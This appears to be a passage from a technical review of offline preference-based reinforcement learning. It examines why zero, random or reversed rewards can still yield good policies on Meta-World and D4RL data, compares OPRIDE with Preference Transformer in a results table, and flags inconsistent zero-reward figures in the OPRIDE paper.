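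Pessimism and narrow data together can explain this. Suppose the reward is 0.5 at every step, $\gamma=0.99$, and a pessimistic algorithm gives actions outside the data a value of 0. Following the recorded behaviour is worth $0.5/(1-0.99)=50$, so the policy stays with it. If one competent controller made all the recordings, imitating them is enough to do the task. The reward matters little because the data contain few bad actions.

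The same argument can work with a reversed reward. If recorded steps earn −0.5 and the algorithm assumes −1 for anything unfamiliar, it values staying with the data at −50 and leaving it at −100. The reversed reward still favours the worst recorded actions, so this approach is much less safe when the data include poor behaviour.

IQL does something similar without explicitly lowering any values. If every reward is zero, correct training gives every state and action a value of zero. All advantages are then zero, so all recorded actions receive equal weight and the policy imitates the data. The policy may perform very well even though every value estimate is wrong.

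Even a constant reward can be informative when episodes end early. With a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, a state from which a hopping robot will fall after 10 more steps has a value of 9.6, while one from which it will stay up for 100 has a value of 63. The robot therefore learns not to fall, which is a large part of the task.

*OPRIDE* repeats the test on Meta-World data of lower quality. Noisy scripted controllers, which know how to do the task, made only 5 per cent of the recordings, whereas they made all of them in Li and colleagues' data. In the other 95 per cent, the controller took a random action with a probability of 80 per cent. The table shows normalised returns, with 10 comparisons for the two methods that learn a reward:

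| Task | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward | Preference Transformer | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee-push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 59.4 |
| disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 6.0 | 26.6 |
| hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 30.2 | 50.3 |
| push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 16.7 | 59.1 |
| push-wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 74.8 | 102.2 |
| soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 51.3 | 45.4 |
| sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 8.0 | 78.5 |
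| Average | 36.7 | 36.2 | 17.8 | 26.9 | 60.2 |

OPRIDE beats all three wrong rewards on every task, so a useful reward does help on these data. But with so few labels, a learned reward can be worse than none. A reward of zero beats Preference Transformer on six of the seven tasks, and it also beats OPRL (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) on six of the seven.

The zero-reward scores may be unreliable. With IQL, a zero reward should give the same policy as plain imitation. *OPRIDE* reports zero-reward scores of 57.5 on push and 38.1 on hammer, but another table in the paper gives 1.2 and 13.2 in a column marked "BC", presumably for behaviour cloning. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

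The tasks also differ in how well their scores measure the quality of a reward. On sweep, OPRIDE scores nearly 50 points more than a zero reward, so a damaging reward error would probably show up in the score. On soccer, the reversed reward does about as well as OPRIDE's learned one, so a good score there is almost no evidence that the reward is right.

This affects how to read the results for STAR and DTR, because both use D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Yang and colleagues chose other data for their main tests of FB-PbRL to avoid the survival instinct. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, Preference Transformer nearly matches IQL with the true reward on the walking and hopping tasks. Its reward model may be accurate, or these datasets may not require an accurate one.

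D4RL scores are sensitive to some reward errors, however. On one hopping dataset, IQL scored 83 with the true reward and 12 with a standard reward model. A low score can therefore reveal a harmful reward, even though a high score can't show that the value estimates are right.

A run with zero reward would be a useful control for PVO, along with the true-reward run described earlier. For example, PVO and IQL both succeed more than 96 per cent of the time on the medium-expert sweep task, and a zero-reward run would show whether that task needs a learned reward.
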